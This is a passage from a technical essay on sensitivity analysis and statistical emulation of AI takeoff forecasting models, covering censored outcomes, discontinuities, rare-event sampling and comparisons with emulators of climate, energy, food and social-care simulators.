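The Sobol indices would not show that someone worried about fast takeoffs should study the second input. Maume-Deschamps and Niang's method needs a finite mean, and its error bars need a finite variance. The 1/t tail has neither, so the analyst has to use the method on the log scale.

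Raguet and Marrel (2018), in *Target and Conditional Sensitivity Analysis with Emphasis on Dependence Measures*, find the sensitivity of a percentile hard to interpret and prefer to study which inputs influence whether an event happens. For the event "takeoff lasts less than a year", this means calculating Sobol indices from the ones and zeros described earlier. If the event has probability p, the variance of those values is p · (1 − p), which is finite however long the other takeoffs last.

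In the lognormal example, p is 0.14. The first-order indices of A, B and C for this event add up to only 0.55, and the total indices are 0.82, 0.55 and 0.28. Interactions matter so much because one low input is often not enough to make takeoff that fast.

In 1980 Spear and Hornberger, who worked on environmental models, used a method that doesn't require indices. They split their runs into those that produced the event and those that didn't, and compared the distribution of each input in the two groups. Epoch AI could do this with its existing 10,000 runs of the Full Takeoff Model, since takeoff lasts less than a year in more than a thousand of them. Davidson describes the result in words: most takeoffs of less than a year happen because the capability gap is small and there is plenty of room to devote more of the world's chips to the largest training run, or because AI has already automated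 much of AI research when takeoff begins.

The inputs that affect whether an extreme event happens can differ from those that affect how extreme it is. Derennes, Morio and Simatos (2019), in *Simultaneous estimation of complementary moment independent and reliability-oriented sensitivity measures*, illustrate this with a system that fails when its output exceeds 3. The output equals X1 when X1 is 3 or less, and X1 plus the absolute value of X2 when X1 is above 3. X2 varies more than X1. On a scale from 0 to 1, the index for whether failure occurs is 0.9987 for X1 and 0 for X2. Among failures, the delta index for the size of the output is 0.08 for X1 and 0.77 for X2. Similarly, one input might determine whether takeoff lasts less than a year, and another whether it lasts eleven months or two weeks.

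### Finding rare takeoffs

A random sample of 10,000 runs contains plenty of takeoffs shorter than a year, but only about one event with a probability of 1 in 10,000. Getting a hundred such events would take a million runs. Subset simulation, a method from structural engineering, reaches them in stages:

1. Run the simulator on, say, 1,000 random sets of inputs and keep the 100 fastest takeoffs.
2. Copy these until there are 1,000 again, and change the inputs of each copy slightly at random.
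3. Run the simulator on the changed inputs. Accept or reject each change by a rule that preserves the input distribution, and reject any change that makes takeoff slower than the slowest of the 100.
4. Keep the 100 fastest of the new set and repeat.

Each stage reaches an event ten times rarer than the last, so four sets of 1,000 runs reach a probability of 1 in 10,000. Each stage usually needs several rounds of changes, because otherwise the copies stay too similar. Derennes and colleagues show that the runs from the final stage can also provide the indices for both occurrence and size, without separate sampling for each.

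If even a few thousand runs are too many, the analyst can use an emulator in the later stages and run the simulator only near the boundary of the event. A common way to choose those runs is to divide the distance between the emulator's prediction and the threshold by the emulator's standard deviation, then run the simulator where this ratio is smallest, because the emulator is most likely to put those inputs on the wrong side of the threshold.

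With g = 1, the three-run emulator of the toy model has the same standard deviation at d = −0.25 and d = 0.25, so a design based on variance alone would give the two points equal priority. But at d = −0.25 the emulator predicts 212 years, more than nine standard deviations from a threshold of three years on the log scale. At d = 0.25 it predicts 2.5 years, less than half a standard deviation from the threshold. The toy model gives 3.9 years there, so the emulator puts this point on the wrong side.

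The error raises the estimated probability of a fast takeoff, one lasting less than three years, from 17% to 30% if d is equally likely to be anywhere from −0.5 to 0.5. In the toy model takeoff is fast when d is above 0.33, but the emulator puts that boundary at 0.20. Adding a simulator run at d = 0.25 and refitting with the same length scale moves the emulator's boundary to 0.33. In this easy case a run at d = −0.25 would have done about as well, because one smooth curve covers the whole range. With many inputs, runs far from the boundary are much less informative about it.

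Derennes and colleagues caution that it is hard to measure how an emulator's errors affect the results of such methods. The emulator may miss a second region of fast takeoffs. The rule would then add runs only around the first region, so the analyst should reserve some runs to spread across the whole input space.

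## How are sudden changes and outcomes that never arrive handled?

In some takeoff simulators, a tiny change in one input decides whether AI progress accelerates or dies out. The toy model behaves this way if takeoff ends only when software becomes infinitely good. With g = 1, software reaches that point after 100 years at d = 0.01 but never reaches it at d = −0.01. A Gaussian process can't fit such a jump, and the analyst can't enter "never" in the training data as a number.

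The jump depends on the milestone as well as the equation. If the milestone is a millionfold improvement, the same two runs reach it after 12.9 and 14.8 years, a difference that is easy to emulate. A ceiling on software progress restores the jump, because a run capped at 1.1 million times the starting level reaches the milestone and one capped at 900,000 times never does.

The AI Futures Model has a threshold of its own. Its fastest takeoffs usually involve what AI Futures Project calls a taste-only singularity, in which each doubling of research speed takes less time than the last purely because AI's research taste improves. Whether this happens depends on two rates:

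length of each doubling / length of the one before = 2^(β/m − 1)

β is how fast ideas get harder to find, and m is how fast research taste improves as effective compute grows. Each doubling takes less time than the last if m is larger than β. In the median case, β/m is 0.315/0.248, or 1.27, so each doubling takes longer and the explosion fizzles out.

Compute keeps growing in this model, so a fizzle usually only delays superintelligence. AI Futures Project's previous model, which held compute fixed, gave more probability to very fast and very slow takeoffs. Growing compute turns the cliff at m = β into a steep slope, which is easier to emulate but still hard.

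### What a jump does to a Gaussian process

Suppose an analyst makes four evenly spaced runs along one input. Takeoff lasts 30 years in the first two runs and one year in the other two. The analyst fits a Gaussian process to the logarithms, with a length scale equal to the spacing between runs. (This is an invented example.)

Halfway between the two one-year runs, the emulator predicts 0.56 years, with a two-standard-deviation range of 0.35 to 0.91, which excludes the true value of one year. Between the two 30-year runs it predicts 53 years. In the middle of the jump it predicts 5.5 years, a takeoff time the simulator never produces.

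The emulator uses the same length scale everywhere, but the jump needs a short one and the flat stretches on either side need a long one. *Modelling Numerical Systems with Two Distinct Labelled Output Classes* (Kimpton, Challenor and Williamson, 2019) explains that the emulator overshoots near the jump and tends to fluctuate elsewhere, and that it becomes less accurate over the whole input space as the jump gets taller. Adding a nugget doesn't help, because the emulator then treats the jump as noise.

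### "2100 or later"

In Davidson's Monte Carlo sample, the Full Takeoff Model reaches full automation before 2100 in 89% of runs. In the other 11%, the program stops before it finds a date, so the 90th percentile for the arrival of AGI (AI that can do all cognitive tasks) is given only as 2100 or later. Statisticians call such a result a censored output.

Censoring doesn't affect the median, since more than half of the runs finish, but it does affect the mean. The published mean date for full automation, 2051.5, was probably calculated by counting unfinished runs as finishing in 2100, which would make it too early. Interpolating between the published percentiles gives a mean of about 2052 with that method, and about 2047 for only the runs that finish.

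The published takeoff times count only runs that reach full automation, so they leave out some long takeoffs. In 90% of runs, AI can do 20% of tasks by 2088, but only 89% of runs reach full automation before 2100. So in at least about 1% of runs, takeoff has begun by 2088 and lasts at least another 12 years.

### Coding "never" as a number

Analysts sometimes record a missing date as some large number so that the software will accept it. This substitution can determine the result of a sensitivity analysis.

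As an illustration, suppose 89% of runs reach a milestone after 25 years on average, with a standard deviation of 15, and the analyst codes the rest as c years. The variance then has two parts, one from the split between arriving and not arriving, and one from the spread of arrival times:

0.89 · 0.11 · (c − 25)² and 0.89 · 15²

The table shows the first part as a share of the total. The column for logarithms assumes that arrival times are lognormal.

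| Code for "never" | Mean of all runs | Share in years | Share on log scale | Share on ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 years | 31 years | 60% | 38% | 29% |
| 180 years | 42 years | 92% | 62% | 29% |
| 1,000 years | 132 years | 99.8% | 84% | 29% |

Suppose one input affects only whether the milestone arrives and another affects only when. With the same simulator and a log scale, the input that affects timing ranks first if runs where the milestone never arrives are coded as 80 years, but the other input ranks first if they are coded as 180.

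Using ranks avoids the problem because all runs in which the milestone never arrives tie for last place, whatever number is used to code them. But the ranking still mixes two questions, and 29% is not a better answer to either. Dropping those runs would not solve this, because an input that affects only whether the milestone arrives would then seem to have no effect.

### Whether, then when

The usual remedy is to emulate the two questions separately. A classifier estimates the probability that the milestone arrives, and a regression estimates the date if it does:

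P(arrives by year t) = P(arrives) · P(by year t, if it arrives)

The classifier can also be a Gaussian process. It models a hidden score h at every combination of inputs and converts the score to a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−h)). The analyst fits the classifier to all the runs and the regression only to runs in which the outcome arrives, so the regression doesn't have to fit the jump.

Ghosh, Gavaghan and Mirams (2018), in *Gaussian process emulation for discontinuous response surfaces*, built a two-part emulator for a simulation of a heart cell exposed to drugs. The simulation's output is how long the cell takes to fire and recover. For some inputs the cell never fires, or fires and never recovers, so there is no duration to report. A classifier predicts which of the three outcomes an input will produce, and a regression predicts the duration when the cell fires and recovers.

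They chose most of the classifier's runs adaptively. After each round, they looked for inputs where the two most likely groups had nearly equal probabilities and ran the simulator there. The new runs gathered along the boundaries between groups, and the error fell faster than with random runs. The classifier used 600 runs with two inputs and 1,500 with four, or several hundred per input, far more than the ten per input that analysts often allow for a smooth output. For the regression with four inputs, they started with 500 runs and added up to 2,500.

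At one second per run, 1,500 runs of the AI Futures Model would take 25 minutes. Fitting the classifier may take longer, because it requires repeated matrix inversions. When Ghosh and colleagues used several thousand runs without an approximation, training took longer than simulating all 100,000 of their test points.

A deterministic simulator has a hard boundary between outcomes, so neighbouring inputs nearly always fall on the same side of it. Kimpton and colleagues criticise ordinary classifiers for ignoring this. Generating outcomes with an independent coin flip at each input, weighted by the classifier's probability, would also distort a pick-freeze analysis. Suppose 89% of runs arrive and the flips have an average variance of 0.02. An input with no effect would then get a total index of about 0.2, because the two runs in a pair can differ by chance. Drawing a whole score function from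 the Gaussian process and cutting it at zero avoids this, since each draw gives one clean boundary.

The analyst then does two sensitivity analyses, one of the zeros and ones and one of the logarithm of the arrival time. In the toy model with no finite milestone, if d ranges from −0.5 to 0.5 and the growth rate g ranges from 0.5 to 2, evenly on a log scale, then whether takeoff ever ends depends entirely on d. The growth rate matters only in the runs where takeoff ends, and it accounts for 14% of the variance in log time there, so g is worth studying only for someone who already believes d is positive.

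Keeping only the runs in which the outcome arrives can make independent inputs dependent. With a deadline of 80 years, takeoff ends in time only if d · g is above 1/80, so any run that finishes in time with a very small d must have a large g. Sobol indices then no longer divide the variance cleanly among the inputs, but Shapley effects still do. In the AI Futures Model, selection raises the share of simulations in which each doubling takes at most about 0.7 times as long as the last, from 17% of all simulations to 35% of those where a superhuman coder arrives in 2027. Part of the increase comes from correlations that the developers built in.

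### One emulator for both sides of the jump

A treed Gaussian process finds the regions automatically. It splits the input space in two at some value of one input, may split each part again, and fits a separate Gaussian process in each region. This takes many runs because each region needs enough for its own emulator. By the rule of ten runs per input, a model with 33 inputs and four regions would need 1,320 runs, and more if the regions differ in size.

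Treed Gaussian processes also split the input space only at right angles to an input's axis, which Kimpton and colleagues consider the method's main weakness. The taste-only threshold is the diagonal line m = β, so the tree would have to approximate it with a staircase of small regions. If the analyst replaces one of the inputs with the ratio β/m, a single split at 1 captures the threshold. For simulators whose equations don't suggest such a ratio, a classifier is more flexible.

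*Emulating computer models with step-discontinuous outputs using Gaussian processes* (Mohammadi, Challenor and colleagues, 2019) keeps a single Gaussian process and changes its covariance function. One option lets the length scale vary across the input space. Another, called warping, stretches the input axis around the jump so that the output looks smooth along it. A third, derived from neural networks with infinitely many units, produces functions that can level off on either side of a steep step.

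They tested these on a step function with two inputs and with five, using ten runs per input. Standard covariance functions had the largest errors, and the neural-network covariance function was among the best. But the test was easy, since the step was at right angles to one input and in the middle of its range. When they moved the step in a one-input example, the neural-network function fitted badly until they added a parameter for the step's location. The tested versions of the other two methods require the analyst to specify which input the step crosses.

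A deep Gaussian process learns the stretching from the runs. It feeds the inputs through one Gaussian process and uses the result as the input to another. Mohammadi and colleagues' warping is a special case with a fixed formula and few parameters, which is why ten runs per input could be enough. A deep Gaussian process has much more to estimate, so it generally needs more runs, especially near the jump, though there is no reliable rule for how many. Its predictions also don't come from two short formulas. For a takeoff model with a known threshold, the two-part method is easier to check, because the analyst can count how many test runs it puts on the wrong side of the threshold.

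### When "never" may only mean "late"

A run that hasn't finished by 2100 might finish in 2105, and a classifier that labels it "never" discards that possibility. A censored-data likelihood keeps it. When fitting the emulator, the analyst uses the probability density of the result for each finished run and, for each unfinished run, the probability that the result lies beyond the limit:

finished at log time y: φ((y − μ)/s) / s

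unfinished at log time c: 1 − Φ((c − μ)/s)

Here μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of log arrival time, and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of a standard normal distribution. A Gaussian process also has to account for correlations between runs, which requires sampling or an approximation. An unfinished run shifts the prediction towards times beyond the limit but doesn't determine how far beyond. It provides less information than a finished run, so the analyst needs extra runs where many are censored.

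The method assumes that the late runs continue the pattern of the others. For example, a lognormal distribution of years since 2022 that matches Davidson's median date and his figure of 89% by 2100 puts the 95th percentile at about 2143 and the 99th at about 2272. If some of the late runs will never reach the outcome, these dates are meaningless.

Medical statisticians face the same problem when a trial ends before every patient has relapsed. A modeller can extend a simulation much further than a trial, for example to 2300, to see which runs finish. But many inputs are paths over time, and the modeller has to decide how they continue. Kwa's path for compute growth, for instance, slows until 2058, and a finish in 2250 would mostly reflect what the modeller assumed after that date.

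### Thresholds that come from the program

Some jumps come from how a model is computed rather than from anything about AI. In his model for METR, Kwa cuts trajectories off at 99.9999% automation "for numerical stability". His equation for research output divides by 1 − f, where f is the automated share, and a computer rounds 1 − f to zero once f is close enough to 1. The cut-off doesn't affect his forecast for 99% automation. But an analyst who asked when automation reaches 99.99999% would get no answer from any run, and might mistake the cut-off for a real barrier to research.

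A model can fail to reach full automation because of the curve chosen for it. In Kwa's model, full automation never happens because the S-shaped curve only approaches 100%. In the AI Futures Model, the curve for coding does reach 100% because it levels off at 105%, a number Kwa calls "somewhat arbitrary". If the midpoint and steepness of such a curve stayed the same, reaching 100% would take 3.0 of Kwa's steps in effective compute with a ceiling of 105%, 4.6 with 101% and 6.9 with 100.1%. The AI Futures Model avoids most of this sensitivity to the ceiling by estimating the compute needed for full automation separately and fitting the curve to it.

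Time steps can cause errors as well. Many simulators calculate growth at the start of a step and hold it constant until the next. In the toy model with d = 0.5 and g = 1, this gives the following times for a millionfold improvement:

| Length of step | Calculated takeoff time |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 7 years |
| 0.5 years | 5 years |
| 0.1 years | 2.7 years |
| exact solution | 2.0 years |

The errors are largest for fast takeoffs, where growth changes most within a step. Long steps also create false jumps. With yearly steps, the program gives 8 years at d = 0.4 and 7 years at d = 0.5. Because it counts only whole years, its result drops from 8 to 7 at a single value of d in that range, while the exact time falls smoothly from 2.5 to 2.0 years.

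To tell a false threshold from a real one, the analyst can make a few runs on each side of the jump and repeat them with half the step length, a different cut-off and a later final year. A real threshold settles at a fixed input value as the steps get shorter, while a jump caused by the program shrinks, moves or disappears. The trajectories also help, because growth slows before a real fizzle, whereas a cut-off stops a curve that was still rising.

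Crashed runs need their own label. In a model with accelerating growth, the program is most likely to crash when the numbers get too large, which happens in the fastest takeoffs. Recording every run without an arrival date as "never" would therefore misclassify some of the fastest takeoffs.

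## How well have emulators worked on comparable models?

One search of the preprint server arXiv and one of the wider web, both in late 2026, found no emulator of an AI takeoff, timelines or risk model. They could easily have missed one, and a forecasting group may have built one without publishing it.

Evidence about how well an emulator would work on AI takeoff and risk models has to come from similar models. The most useful comparisons are with simulators that have self-reinforcing growth, an optimising planner, or inputs based on little data.

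### Climate-economy models

The models most similar to GATE are integrated assessment models, which combine models of the economy and the climate. The economy emits carbon dioxide, the resulting warming damages the economy, and a social planner decides how much to spend on cutting emissions. The best known is DICE, by the economist William Nordhaus. Researchers often use these models to calculate the social cost of carbon, the value of the damage done by one more tonne of emissions.

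Miftakhova (2019), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Optimal Climate Policies*, emulated DICE with a polynomial chaos expansion. She concluded that only varying all the inputs over their whole ranges gives a trustworthy picture of the uncertainty. She also found that the results agree with what economists can prove about such models, provided the analyst pays attention to how the model is built.

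That agreement suggests a test for takeoff emulators that needs little computation. When research output is constant, Kwa's model has the same exact solution as the toy model, so an emulator of Kwa's model should reproduce that solution.

Harenberg, Marelli and colleagues had proposed the same approach for economics in general in *Uncertainty quantification and global sensitivity analysis for economic models* (2019). They rank the inputs by Sobol indices and show whether each one raises or lowers the output with univariate effects, which are curves much like those Kwa plotted for his model. Both the indices and the curves are calculated directly from the coefficients of the expansion.

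DICE has no random shocks, which makes it fairly easy to solve. With shocks, a solution has to specify what to do in every situation that might arise. *Deep uncertainty quantification* (Friedl, Kübler and colleagues, 2023) reports that solving one such model once can take more than 100,000 hours of processor time, and that Sobol indices typically need thousands of solutions. At that rate, even 1,000 solutions would take more than 100 million hours.

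Their method avoids this by solving the model once for all values of the inputs:

1. Give a neural network the current state of the economy and climate, plus the uncertain inputs. The network returns the planner's choices.
2. Simulate a path using those choices, and measure how badly they violate the equations that an optimal plan must satisfy.
3. Adjust the network to reduce the violations, and repeat until they are small.
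4. Use the trained network to calculate the social cost of carbon for a set of input combinations, and fit a Gaussian process to the results.
5. Add combinations until the Gaussian process's leave-one-out error falls below a chosen limit, then calculate the sensitivity indices from it.

The whole calculation takes minutes to hours on a laptop. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) restates the method and suggests using adaptive sampling to choose the extra combinations in step 5.

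Friedl and colleagues varied six inputs:

| Input | Range | Effect of raising it on the social cost of carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Planner's initial estimate of climate feedback | 0.45 to 0.73 | rises |
| Variance of that estimate | 0.01 to 0.04 | none |
| Damage parameter | 0.002 to 0.008 | rises |
| Yearly discount for impatience | 1% to 2% | falls |
| Aversion to risk | 5 to 10 | none |
| Willingness to shift consumption between years | 0.5 to 0.95 and 1.05 to 2 | rises |

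The initial estimate of climate feedback accounted for the most variance in 2020, 2050 and 2100, and the damage parameter was the other main source. This held even in a version of the model where the planner learns about the feedback from observed temperatures.

### How far the climate result carries over

Climate sensitivity, meaning how much the planet eventually warms if the carbon dioxide in the air doubles, has a long upper tail. As with takeoff time in the toy model, calculating it means dividing by an uncertain number that can be small. If f is the share of warming that feedbacks cause (for example, because melting ice exposes darker ground), climate sensitivity is

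1.2 / (1 − f) degrees

As f approaches 1, the warming goes to infinity, just as 1/(d · g) does when d approaches zero. But Friedl and colleagues cap f at 0.85, which limits the warming to 8 degrees. The planner's initial estimates of f, from 0.45 to 0.73, correspond to only 2.2 to 4.4 degrees. The Gaussian process therefore never covered the part of the tail where variances become infinite.

Climate scientists can justify such limits with measured temperatures and evidence about past climates, but nobody has a record of earlier takeoffs that would justify a similar limit on d.

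The ranking depends on the other ranges too. Friedl and colleagues describe their inputs as "subjectively selected" and treat every value in each range as equally likely. The damage parameter varies by a factor of four and the discount rate by a factor of two. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of climate economics for the British government used a discount rate of 0.1%, far below their range. Widening the range to include that value would make the discount rate look more important.

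Emulators are largely untested on sudden changes. The model has equations for tipping points, at which damage increases abruptly, but the results leave them out. The calculations also become unstable when the willingness to shift consumption is close to 1, so Friedl and colleagues excluded values between 0.95 and 1.05. An analyst of GATE might similarly have to exclude values for which its solver fails, which would be harder to justify if the failures occurred in the fastest takeoffs.

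The method also uses one emulator to train another. The leave-one-out test compares the Gaussian process with the neural network's results, so it can't detect the network's own errors. Only the violations measured in step 2 can reveal those. Friedl and colleagues then calculate the indices from the Gaussian process's average predictions, so the indices don't account for emulator error.

Their 2023 draft is marked preliminary, and some of its claims are stronger than its tables support. According to the abstract, resolving the uncertainty about climate sensitivity takes about a decade. In the simulations, a planner takes 5 years to rule out the extreme values with 99% confidence if doubling carbon dioxide causes 2 degrees of warming, 16 years if it causes 3.4 degrees, and 27 years in the most dangerous case, 4.5 degrees.

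Letting the planner learn also reduces the social cost of carbon by as much as half in some cases. No sensitivity index measures this reduction, because it comes from changing the equations rather than an input. The Full Takeoff Model's ranking leaves out the effect of AI's help with research for the same reason.

The solution method does seem to carry over to GATE. GATE currently tunes about 800 numbers for each set of inputs, whereas a network trained as Friedl and colleagues propose would cover all the sets at once. The network could also make yearly replanning practical, because a planner surprised by the returns to research would use it to look up the best choice for the new situation. Someone would still have to test whether the network can solve GATE's equations accurately when growth is accelerating.

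### Food and energy models

Some models have better evidence for their input ranges, including the model of the world's food system that van Greevenbroek (2026) documents in *Sensitivity Analysis*. It can be emulated with polynomial chaos, two kinds of tree ensemble or splines. The main configuration uses 4,096 runs and reserves the last 15%, or about 614, for testing. Because the runs follow a Sobol sequence, the remaining training set is still evenly spaced. All the emulators use the same runs, so it is easy to check whether they rank the inputs in the same order.

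Each range has a written justification. For methane, the documentation combines two independent uncertainties of about 40%, one in how much methane farming emits and the other in how much warming the gas causes:

√(0.40² + 0.40²) = 0.57

It rounds this to 50% and calls the rounding conservative. The rounding reduces the input's variance by about 23%. So even a range based on published confidence intervals involves some judgment, though a reader can find and undo it. The inputs for crop yields and food waste rest on less formal evidence, so the model gives them uniform distributions.

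The takeoff models could copy this practice without an emulator. A written justification for Kwa's automation slowness range, for instance, would let readers see why his colleague would start it at 2.1 instead of 1.5, though it wouldn't supply the missing evidence.

Van Greevenbroek also separates uncertainties from policy choices. Governments set the price on greenhouse gas emissions, so the analysis can fix it at several values and calculate the indices of the remaining inputs at each one. A takeoff analyst could treat a legal limit on training compute the same way. Giving the limit a probability distribution and ranking it beside the returns to research would confuse a policy choice with an uncertainty.

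*Policy Robustness & Uncertainty in Model-based Decision Support for the Energy Transition* (2025) emulates FTT:Power, a simulator of how the world changes its sources of electricity. FTT:Power is closer in size to the AI Futures Model, with 30 inputs, half technical or economic and half policies. The paper fits a separate Gaussian process to each output, which are onshore wind capacity, solar capacity and power sector emissions, each in 2030, 2040 and 2050. In this simulator, growth leads to more growth because technologies get cheaper as companies build more of them. However, demand for electricity limits that growth, and a takeoff simulator may have no comparable limit within the period of interest.

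The example shows that analysts build Gaussian processes with about as many inputs as the AI Futures Model has, but it doesn't show that a Gaussian process would emulate a takeoff model accurately.

Separate emulators for separate years are a good idea for takeoff models as well. In the toy model, with d between −0.5 and 0.5 and g between 0.5 and 2, evenly on a log scale, the shares of the variance in log time change greatly with the milestone (an illustrative calculation):

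| Milestone | Share for d | Share for g |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold improvement | 6% | 94% |
| Hundredfold improvement | 74% | 26% |
| Millionfold improvement | 96% | 4% |

Today's growth rate, g, determines when the first doubling ends, while the millionfold milestone depends almost entirely on the strength of the feedback. An analyst who emulated only the last milestone would miss that g is the input to measure for a short-term forecast. Bazyleva, Garibay and Roy argue in *Global Sensitivity Analysis using Polynomial Chaos Expansion on the Grassmann Manifold* that standard sensitivity methods are limited for models where the sequence of events matters, and they propose a method for such models.

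### An agent-based model where a Gaussian process failed

*Using Machine Learning to Emulate Agent-Based Simulations* (Angione, Silverman and Yaneske, 2020) compared nine kinds of emulator on a simulation of social care in the United Kingdom. The simulation covers 1860 to 2050, and the people in it move house, form couples, grow old and look after relatives. The output is the yearly cost of social care per person in 2050. Angione and colleagues varied 10 of the 22 adjustable inputs in four separate sets of 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 runs, and kept a fifth of each set for testing.

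The table gives the mean squared error on the test runs for six of the nine methods. A support vector machine predicts from a new point's similarity to selected training runs.

| Emulator | 200 runs | 400 runs | 800 runs | 1,600 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Support vector machine (non-linear) | 5.25 | 2.59 | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| Gaussian process | 4.28 | 1.93 | 0.33 | 37.02 |
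| Gradient-boosted trees | 3.78 | 2.53 | 0.45 | 2.77 |
| Single decision tree | 19.73 | 14.32 | 3.86 | 2.25 |
| Linear regression | 5.24 | 4.37 | 13.44 | 24.18 |

The neural network had the smallest error at every training-set size. The Gaussian process had the second-smallest error with 400 and 800 runs, but the largest with 1,600. The neural network was also the slowest to train, taking almost 12 minutes with 1,600 runs, compared with 18 seconds for the Gaussian process.

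A mean squared error is hard to interpret without the variance of the test outputs, but the decision tree's error puts an upper limit on that variance. With 1,600 runs, the tree predicted the same cost for every input and had an error of 2.25, so the variance was at most 2.25. The neural network's Q² was therefore at most about 0.92, and the Gaussian process's was at most about −15. Apart from the neural network and the non-linear support vector machine, every other method had a larger error than the decision tree.

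Angione and colleagues say the Gaussian process failed because it assumes smoothness and the simulator's output changes too abruptly. That may be right, but other results in the paper cast doubt on the larger designs. They ran a principal component analysis, which looks for variables that rise and fall together. Ten unrelated inputs on a common scale would each contribute about a tenth of the variance, so it would take seven components to reach 70%. It did take seven with 200 and 400 runs, but with 1,600 runs a single component accounted for 90% of the variance.

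That would normally mean that most of the inputs rose and fell together, so the runs lay near one diagonal of the input space and left most of it empty. The design or the analysis may contain a mistake. If the design does, the Gaussian process's collapse at 1,600 runs and the neural network's success are both poor evidence of how these methods would perform with an evenly spread design.

An earlier attempt with different software also failed. Using the 400-run design, a program called GEM-SA estimated a mean cost of 11,893 and a variance of 5.41 billion, which implies a standard deviation of about 73,600, more than six times the mean. Angione and colleagues treat this as a sign that the emulator couldn't fit the data. A few enormous costs could also produce such numbers, in which case taking logarithms might have helped. But the Gaussian process that came second with 400 runs used the same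 design, so the choice of software and settings seems to have mattered a great deal.

Randomness is another possible cause. Each run starts with a random population, and Angione and colleagues ran the simulator only once at each combination of inputs, so they couldn't tell whether two neighbouring costs differed because of the inputs or by chance. Saves and colleagues warn that existing methods often fail to separate the simulator's noise from the emulator's error, and that analysts may then mistake noise for an effect of the inputs.

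For takeoff models, the most important limitation is how Angione and colleagues chose the input ranges. They experimented with the simulator and cut each range where the results became highly unrealistic, with populations that collapsed or exploded. In a takeoff model, forecasters want to understand the explosive runs, and the main alternative is runs where growth dies out. An emulator that works well after both kinds of run have been removed hasn't been shown to work for takeoff models.

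Angione and colleagues also compared only the emulators' predictions. They didn't calculate Sobol indices, so their results don't show whether the neural network would have ranked the inputs better than the Gaussian process. Today's main takeoff simulators use equations instead of simulated people, so the result applies more directly to a future model with many competing companies and governments. For such a model, it would be sensible to try both a neural network and a Gaussian process, and to repeat some runs with different random seeds.

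### Does accurate prediction give accurate sensitivity results?

A neural network emulator of GCAM, a model of the world's energy, land use and climate, predicts 22,528 of the model's outputs for different years, regions and economic sectors. Its median R², a score that works like Q², was 0.998 for the outputs but only 0.812 for how strongly the outputs respond to the inputs.

An emulator with a score of 0.998 can still misjudge the effect of a weak input. Its typical error is about 4.5% of the output's standard deviation, which is small compared with the whole range of results but can be as large as that effect. The analyst measures an input's effect by subtracting one prediction from another, which removes most of the output's value but not the errors.

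*Emulation of CPU-demanding reactive transport models* (2018) is closer to the optimistic view, arguing that sensitivity analysis doesn't necessarily require a very accurate emulator. One of its simulators uses eight inputs to predict the concentration of dissolved uranium over time. The paper compares first-order indices for the highest concentration, calculated from the simulator, a Gaussian process and a neural network. All three calculations use the same 240 test points, so differences between the indices come from the emulators rather than from sampling.

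The comparison isolates emulator error well, but 240 points are too few for accurate indices. The paper describes even 2,500 samples as low for a nonlinear model with eight inputs. An emulator could match the simulator on those 240 points, and the indices computed from either could still be wrong for a weak input.

The two results are compatible if the analyst only wants to find a few dominant inputs. A rough emulator would probably be enough to show that β and automation slowness matter more than most of the inputs in Kwa's model, but it might not be enough to show which of the two matters more. Kwa's model is fast enough to answer that without an emulator, so analysts could also use it to test emulators before trusting one on GATE. They could fit an emulator to a few hundred runs, calculate the sensitivity indices, and compare them with indices from the model itself. The test would also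 show how many runs the emulator needs when growth feeds on itself.
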